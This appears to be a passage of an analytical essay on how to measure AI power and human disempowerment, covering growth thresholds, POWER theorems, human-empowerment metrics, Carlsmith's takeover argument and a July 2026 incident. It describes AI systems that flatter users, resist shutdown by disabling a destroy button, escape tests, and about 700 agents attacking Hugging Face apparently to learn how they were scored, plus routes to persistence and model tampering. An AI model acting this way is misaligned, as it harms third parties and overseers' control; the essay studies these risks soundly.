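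Davidson also finds a version of the argument more convincing than he expected. In his example, about twenty companies build advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they flatter people and play down long-term dangers. People prefer these systems because they are pleasant and bring an immediate advantage over rivals. Users come to believe that AI systems should be free to pursue goals of their own, however worthless, and that the distant future doesn't matter. Cautious investors who demand truthful AI keep some influence, but they start fewer companies and own less of the economy each year.

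This version depends on AI being slightly misaligned for a long time, and Davidson doubts that this would be stable. If the systems were reasonably honest, people could use millions of them to improve alignment further. If they were dishonest enough to sabotage that work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He adds that a slow process gives people time to study it and respond. But withdrawing the systems can also become harder during that time, so Davidson's objection is strong only if people respond before it becomes too hard. The hospital's directors, for example, would have found it much easier to change their minds before they dismissed the radiologists.

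Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument on sociological grounds. He observes that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence could feed on itself but none that would slow it down. In their account, society slides towards disaster without strikes, mass movements or serious political conflict, which would be historically very unusual. He also points out that people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over could cause a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before AI is able to take over.

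This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but the opposition might still fail. A strike by workers whom nobody needs would have little effect, so much depends on when the opposition happens.

Some of the dispute is about words. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that "gradual disempowerment" combines several scenarios, only some of which make sense to him. If a thousand owners directed an automated economy while eight billion people had no say, AI would do nearly all the work, but a few people would still control the economy. Under a definition based on whether AI has more influence than "humanity", this would count as human control, though most people would probably disagree.

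### Economic growth as a threshold

Economists could try to avoid these questions by measuring output instead. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines *explosive growth* as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the total output of all countries. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 per cent a year, it would double every two or three years (Davidson, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). After a decade at that rate, it would be almost 14 times its original size.

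Part of the argument that AI could accelerate economic growth comes from history. For most of the past 10,000 years, a richer world could feed more people, and more people had more ideas, which made the world richer still. Growth therefore accelerated. The cycle broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children, so extra wealth no longer produced many more inventors. AI could restore the cycle, because a richer economy could build more computers and run more AI researchers on them.

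Growth would then speed up. Suppose, for example, that an economy takes ten years to double its machines and AI workers. With the same technology, its output would also double, and the next doubling would take another ten years. If the workers' inventions raise output 2.2-fold instead, the economy can invest more relative to its size, and the next doubling takes about nine years. The one after that takes about eight. This would continue until the economy ran short of something it could not produce fast enough, such as energy or land.

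OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions by people who work on AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive by Davidson's standard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent or more, and a researcher at Anthropic advised people to consider annual doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

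Growth thresholds are also common in forecasts of AI. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, gives the example of Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Kokotajlo also quotes Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Starting from 3 per cent, that would match Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent, although Davidson's threshold requires the growth to happen, not just to be possible.

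Kokotajlo objects that an AI takeover might happen before growth accelerates. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the value of what people produce, and much of what matters in a struggle for control adds little to it. An AI system that gained access to an army's communications could change who governs a country within a week, without any change in GDP. Technology can also improve much faster than the rest of the economy adapts to it. If AI designs a better power station in an afternoon, builders still need years to put it up, and the design won't affect growth figures until they finish. A government that relied on rapid growth as a warning might therefore be warned too late.

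When a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested looking at individual countries, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, since growth would accelerate there first. A country with 1 per cent of the world economy could grow by 50 per cent a year and add only half a percentage point to world growth. But he thought most of his objections applied to national figures too.

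An economy could also pass the threshold for explosive growth while remaining under human control. It could grow by 30 per cent a year, for example, while elected governments set the rules and everyone owned shares in the machines. Fast growth probably makes control harder to keep, because laws and elections would not speed up with it, so growth should be watched closely. But a growth figure does not measure task share, unreviewed decisions or withdrawal cost, or show who receives the income.

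### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Mathematical work on AI risk defines power more directly, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues give one such definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their model is an agent that moves between a finite number of states, with a goal that gives each state a value. The agent's POWER in a state (capitalized in the paper) is the average, across randomly drawn goals, of the best the agent could do for each goal from that state.

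Suppose the agent can choose one of several final outcomes, and each goal gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1. With one outcome available, the agent gets 1/2 on average. With two, it can pick the better one and gets 2/3, and with three it gets 3/4. Being switched off leaves only one outcome, so an agent usually has more POWER if it stays on. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with the right structure, the best plan for most goals keeps options open and avoids being shut down. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended this result from agents that plan perfectly to many other ways of making decisions.

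An action that gives more POWER is not always more likely to be the best one. For example, with ten equally likely goals, one action might score 0.6 on six of them and zero on the other four, while a second scores 0.5 on the six and 1 on the four. The second gives more POWER, averaging 0.7 compared with 0.36, but the first is better for six of the ten goals. Turner and colleagues prove the same point with an example in which the POWER values are 3/4 and 2/3.

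POWER is useful for studying what machines might tend to do, but less useful for measuring how much control they have. It assumes that an agent plans perfectly, whereas real agents miss opportunities. It also applies to one agent at a time, so a new source of cheap energy could raise the POWER of both people and machines without determining which would win a conflict between them.

### Adding up human power

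Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham measure people's power instead of the machine's. They proposed the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and developed the theory further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They want AI systems to try to increase this measure, but it could also help people judge how much influence they have lost. It has four steps:

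1. For each goal a person might have, estimate the chance that the person would achieve it, and reduce this number if it would take a long time. Call the result C. A goal that the person has already reached gets a C of 1.
2. Calculate the person's power, I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum covers all the goals. Heitzig and Potham think 2 is a natural choice for ζ.
3. Combine everyone's power into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all the people. A larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful.
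4. Combine P over future times and possible futures into a long-term measure, L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP))^ρ]. The inner sum covers times t, with γ reducing the weight of later ones, and E is the average over possible futures. The numbers η and ρ give extra weight to times and futures in which people have little power.

Power is measured in bits, and the measure gives much more weight to goals a person can achieve reliably. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If their chance of success is only 50% whichever goal they choose, each goal contributes 0.5² = 0.25, the sum is 2, and they have log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

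The step that combines people's power matters most for the argument about gradual disempowerment. With ξ set to 1, two people have the following combined power:

| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Combined power, P |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 6 | −0.02 |

The total stays close to the weaker person's power, however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham prove that if eight people each have one bit of power and ξ is 3, no gain to seven of them can justify taking away the eighth person's bit. By this measure, an economy controlled by a thousand owners is a disaster, even though people control it. Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether that outcome is likely, but it would lower P if it happened.

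The numbers depend on how the analyst lists the goals. If someone can certainly visit France, the analyst can count that as one goal, worth 0 bits, or list thirty French towns as separate goals, worth 4.9 bits in total. The numbers also depend on the size of the population. Adding a third person with 3 bits to the first row would reduce the combined power from 2 to 1.4, although nobody would have lost anything, so comparing P between populations of different sizes makes little sense. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise, along with the question of who counts as human.

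Calculating the measure for a real society would require a model of how the world works and how people would behave under every goal. Errors in that model could make people look more powerful than they are. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper uses small theoretical examples, and they say the approach still needs independent attempts to break it. They leave for later the question of how much power people have over one another, which is a large part of what most people mean by political power.

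The measure leaves out the machine's own power. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only the system can understand. Human power rises, but the machine's may rise faster. If it does, an official who tracked only P would see steady improvement while people lost power relative to the machine.

One of Heitzig and Potham's examples concerns what a person loses when an AI system is withdrawn. The person has more power with the system's help than without it. The person may also have buttons that pause or destroy the system, and the system can disable either one. They find that a system designed to increase human power would usually disable the destroy button, because destruction would remove its help permanently. It would normally leave the pause button working, unless the person was too likely to press either button or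 would lose too much power during the pause.

The warehouse's AI would therefore probably let the staff pause it, but the hospital's might not, even if its makers had designed it to protect people's power. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or turn against people at any time. It would then have a reason to keep the hospital able to run without it.

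## What separates local success from effects on civilisation

An AI system can succeed completely in one place and leave most of society unchanged. A hospital that cannot run without its AI, for example, has lost some control over its own affairs, but the country can still pass laws, train new radiologists and send patients elsewhere. People who argue that AI could overpower humanity often infer from such local successes that a somewhat better system would prevail everywhere, but that inference needs separate support.

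### One modern person in the Stone Age

Suppose an engineer travels back 20,000 years with no equipment. She knows that germs cause disease, that steel is iron with a little carbon in it, and roughly how a steam engine works. But nobody on Earth has smelted metal, she can't speak to anyone, and unlike the hunters she meets, she doesn't know which local berries are poisonous. She would struggle to survive the winter and would almost certainly not conquer the world.

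Carlsmith suggests that a single human with no tools and no education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. One participant in *Superintelligence 8* thought that human abilities 20,000 years ago were closer to those of chimpanzees than to those of people with the internet and modern technology. Another replied that people had by then spread all over the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. These observations are compatible, since fire, clothing and stone tools let people live in new climates but took many generations to develop.

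The traveller would have much better prospects if she could take supplies with her. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, imagines sending someone back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. Such a person could conceivably gain a dominant share of wealth and power. With antibiotics, radios and a few thousand rifles, she could probably find allies quickly, though she would be relying on the work of millions of other people.

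An AI system would know most of what people have written, but it would start without the rifles in the Stone Age comparison. The comparison is still too reassuring in one respect, because the system would start in a world that already has factories, banks and people who work for money, so it could order a machine part without first teaching anyone to smelt iron. The comparison is too alarming in another respect, because the hunters could not have understood the engineer's plans, whereas the people who run data centres know how computers work and how to turn them off.

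### What speed is worth

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis (2014) uses a comparison with elephants and mice to argue that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He also rejects the stronger idea that a very intelligent machine could easily outsmart eight billion people working together to stop it from enslaving or killing them.

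MIRI replies that Bostrom never claimed that a machine would be omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has limits, and a machine might have a similar advantage over humans. MIRI also doubts that animals are good evidence. A machine could think far faster than any brain, and engineers could edit and copy it. Evolution could not easily have produced such features, so their absence in nature is weak evidence about how much power they would give a machine.

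Davis and MIRI disagree about speed. Davis says that running faster only saves time. If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, but takes ten times as long. That is true for work such as a mathematical proof, which is worth about as much next year as today, but not for a contest. If an attacker needs one hour to find a flaw in a bank's software and the bank needs ten hours to find and repair it, the attacker can exploit it first.

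MIRI calculates that a machine that thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. Interviewed by Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo gave the more modest example of 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists working a thousand times faster than normal, who would get through 500 years of work in six months.

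Ngo conceded that such scientists would find it much harder to deal with the outside world. MIRI adds that people could monitor the work more easily when a discovery has to wait for equipment such as a huge particle accelerator. Speed should therefore bring the most power in activities such as trading, computer security and written persuasion.

Ngo also gave a reason to expect AI's abilities to develop unevenly. Humans evolved to gather resources, hunt, fight and move into new areas, but not to do mathematical research or reason about economics. If people are relatively bad at the tasks for which they find AI most useful, AI may surpass them at those tasks first and at gaining power only later. He offered this as a hope, and he expects sufficiently intelligent systems to surpass people at all of these things eventually. Still, his argument implies that outperforming mathematicians is weak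 evidence that an AI could defeat a government.

### Three hundred million copies

Davis may be right about a single clever machine but wrong about the danger, because software is easy to copy. Some people who worry about a takeover argue that a system no more intelligent than a person would be enough, because whoever trained it could run so many copies that they would rival humanity in numbers.

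The usual calculation assumes, based on estimates in a report by Ajeya Cotra, that training an AI system with human abilities takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the same computing could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population.

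| Change to the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 317 million copies for a year |
| Each copy needs ten times as much computing | 32 million |
| Half the computing goes on further training | 159 million |
| Training takes ten times as much computing | 3.2 billion |
| Copies work all day and night, people 1,800 hours a year | 317 million copies do the hours of 1.5 billion people |

Cotra's central estimate for running a copy was about ten times the figure in the calculation, which would give the 32 million copies in the second row. But her central estimates for training were also higher, and using all her central estimates together would raise the number of copies. Even 32 million skilled workers would be far more than any company employs, so a tenfold error in the figure for running a copy does not refute the argument.

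One reader pointed out that a company might spend its whole budget renting computers for training and have no money left to run copies of the trained system. This would probably only cause a delay, because investors who had funded a speculative project would likely invest as much again once it had worked.

The argument's assumption that the copies would coordinate against people is weaker than its arithmetic. A reader objected that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems could make them stop cooperating. The reply was that systems developed in very similar ways may be more like one another than like humans. That is plausible for exact copies of one model but less clear for systems from rival companies.

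People could also disconnect the computers. Supporters of the argument expect companies to put AI into every part of the economy because it is profitable, so the copies would already be working with robots, money and perhaps weapons before any conflict began. The copies would then need somewhere safe from shutdown, which they might get through human helpers. Otherwise, a few companies could stop all 317 million of them by turning off their data centres.

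It is unclear whether people would act in time to stop an AI takeover. Supporters compare a takeover to a revolution, in which people may go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replied that a revolution divides people, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to unite. The reader admitted, though, that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is imperfect.

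Machines with ordinary human skills, rather than genius, could threaten civilisation if enough copies acted together and controlled enough resources. But calculating the number of copies doesn't establish how much they control, which depends largely on what people have already given them.

### From a trillion dollars to disempowerment

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes the distance between a serious failure and the end of human control explicit. The argument has six steps, all to happen by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

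1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what having power over people would achieve.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Making systems that would never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than making systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for example by collectively causing more than a trillion dollars of damage, in 2021 dollars.
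5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six steps at about 5 per cent in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He called the original estimate highly unstable, and multiplying six probabilities makes the total sensitive to small changes. If all six steps were equally likely, raising the probability of each from about 61 to 68 per cent would double the total from 5 to 10 per cent.

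The important gap between local and global effects is the one between the fourth and fifth steps. A trillion dollars is about a hundred times the damage from NotPetya, but the world economy produces that much in a little over three days. The covid-19 pandemic cost many trillions of dollars, and people still governed their own countries afterwards. An AI failure could therefore easily pass Carlsmith's threshold and still be one that humanity recovers from.

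Suppose two people agree that the chance of reaching the fourth step is 20 per cent, and that permanent disempowerment would certainly be a catastrophe. One thinks a tenth of such failures would grow into disempowerment, and the other thinks half would. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are therefore 2 per cent and 10 per cent. They differ only about how likely the failures are to keep growing once they have started.

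*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a related set of claims, but its version of the fourth step is only that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, with no threshold for damage. The claim would hold even if such a system only tried to get extra computing time and failed at once. Evidence for it would therefore be much weaker evidence that humanity could lose control, because a high-impact failure would still have to happen.

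Carlsmith thinks a failure might keep growing because the systems could resist people's attempts to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a planning system that aimed to keep its power might also try to spread and to evade removal. The fifth step also counts all such systems together, so no single system needs a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world.

Disempowerment also differs from damage. Filan asked Ngo to imagine an ordinary economy in which everyone paid half their income to AI "overlords". Ngo thought people should fear this outcome, just as gorillas should have feared humans taking over the world, because some gorillas might be treated kindly but the decision would no longer be theirs. In such a world, humanity would have lost control even though people might be richer than they are today and an insurer would find no losses.

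### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, not intelligence, is the right thing to measure. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people owe theirs to knowledge and tools. An engineer sent back to the Stone Age would lose most of her power because she would no longer have her tools.

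Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear that growing capability will give AI systems more power, and that more power will lead to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They think people who worry about superintelligence are too pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and so rely on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from becoming powerful.

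The methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI come largely from existing engineering. Companies can give a program only the access it needs, build circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and make its actions reversible. They can also audit it before use and monitor it afterwards. Davis similarly proposed in 2014 that conventional, well-understood programs should control things like the power grid and nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because either the person would start approving decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

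Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. This is convincing for a shop's stock-control program but less so for a system whose errors harm people other than its buyer, and they do want regulation where companies can leave others to bear the harm from poor safety. They also accept that one AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. A theory based on power can be expected to have these exceptions, because an AI system might have a great deal of power in each case.

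The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that intelligence and power have always gone together to some extent. The most powerful people are not the cleverest, but they hire clever people, such as physicists. An AI system could likewise hire people and other AI systems. This is a fair point about how capability can turn into power, though the system would still need money and someone willing to accept payment from it.

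A more serious disagreement is about whom the machine is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. The essay replies that this is true by construction, since any improvement in AI also improves the human-AI team. It uses chess to show that the human can stop adding anything to that team. For years after Deep Blue's victory, Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to the essay, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

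Narayanan and Kapoor attribute AI's advantage in chess to speed, which they think matters in few other fields. The essay responds with the example of predicting protein structures, where it says human accuracy had stalled at around 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90, and where slow reactions were not the obstacle. That example weakens their claim that people are already close to the limit in most fields. It does not show that AlphaFold has power over anyone, since biologists decide what to do with its predictions.

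The comparison between AI and people with AI matters most in a conflict, where the result depends on whether the people's AI is on their side. A security team with a good, honest assistant may be a match for a system that has escaped. If the assistant is a copy of the escaped system and shares its goals, the team would be better off without it.

### Forecasting and persuasion as tests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about AI and trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think the best people are already close to the limit in both, because much of the remaining error comes from chance.

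Unavoidable uncertainty limits how much superhuman skill can improve a forecast. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election, and that forecasts are scored by the square of their error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A human team that says 60 per cent expects 0.22. Superhuman skill improves the expected score by only 0.01, because the remaining 0.21 is unavoidable.

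Now suppose the team has overlooked some evidence, and the true chance is 95 per cent. The perfect forecaster would score about 0.05 on average, while the team that says 60 per cent would score 0.17. The gap is twelve times as large as before. So the prediction depends on how much information people miss. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that people cannot infer how random the world is from the limits of their own understanding.

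The essay describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", which are two very different verdicts. The forecasting prediction is about trained people, particularly teams, so an AI that beat amateurs or one expert working alone would not falsify it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where events people call 70 per cent likely happen more or less often than that. If a simple formula that corrected a team's forecasts erased the AI's lead, they could reasonably say they had been right.

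The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026, in which AI systems moved opinions further than elite debaters, do not quite test the prediction either, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to the £1 bonus in the 2026 experiment.

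Those results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If the best human persuaders were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI should not have beaten champion debaters so clearly. It won mainly by writing faster, so speed matters in conversation as well as in chess, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have underestimated how many human activities depend partly on speed.

Even if both predictions failed completely, a superhuman forecaster of elections would change nothing until someone placed a bet or followed its advice.

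### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test scored them. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack and moved to contain them.

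The incident is alarming evidence of capability, because hundreds of agents acted together against a real company that nobody had asked them to attack. It is much more limited evidence of power, since the agents affected one company for three days and their owner could then act against them. Four features kept the incident local.

| Feature | July 2026 | What a much wider effect would need |
|---|---|---|
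| Scale | about 700 agents against one company | many more agents, or a target on which many organisations depend |
| Persistence | a three-day attack by agents that OpenAI could contain | copies that keep running after their owner tries to stop them |
| Resources | agents running as part of a test | a lasting supply of computers, money and human or robotic labour |
| Human response | disclosure within days, then containment | people who notice too late, disagree, or cannot afford to act |

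Even a very large attack would have to persist to affect civilisation. If 700,000 agents had attacked a thousand companies, the damage might have been enormous, but OpenAI could still have ended the attack by stopping the test. The agents' apparent aim would also have limited them, because a system trying to learn how a test works has little reason to continue once it has found out or the test is over. If its aim were to keep running, it would have a reason to resist every attempt to stop it.

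Persistence depends on resources. A copy of an AI system on a stolen server lasts only until the owner notices the electricity bill or replaces the machine. To last for years, copies would need a steady income and people to maintain the hardware, willingly or unknowingly. Getting these is much harder than breaking into a company, but it would become easier if businesses routinely let AI agents rent computers and pay suppliers without human approval.

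The human response in July was good enough, but it was not fast. OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable attackers a week after the attack ended. If the 700 agents had been able to copy themselves and had doubled every day, they would have numbered about 90,000 by then and passed the 317 million in the earlier calculation after 19 days. They would almost certainly have run out of computers long before that, and people would have noticed the missing computers, but a week's delay leaves little time to stop a system that can spread.

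Larger institutions usually react more slowly than a company. Ngo, interviewed by Filan, pointed out that the world needed decades to take global warming seriously, and that even the coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking. He saw no reason to expect a fast enough response to AI unless people prepared in advance. A company facing a break-in can also stop a test without harming anyone, which is an easier decision than a government faces when a system runs its hospitals.

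The containment in July is therefore only weak evidence that people could contain a system that has lasting resources or that many of them depend on. It is better evidence that they could contain the next agents to escape a test, provided that those agents are no better at hiding and somebody is still watching.

The number of agents can also be a poor guide to how far an effect spreads. Many developers build their products from models they download from Hugging Face. If an attacker secretly altered one popular model, the change could reach thousands of companies through their routine updates, without the attacker having to break into any of them. Whether the problem stayed local would depend on how soon someone noticed and whether the companies had kept an older copy.
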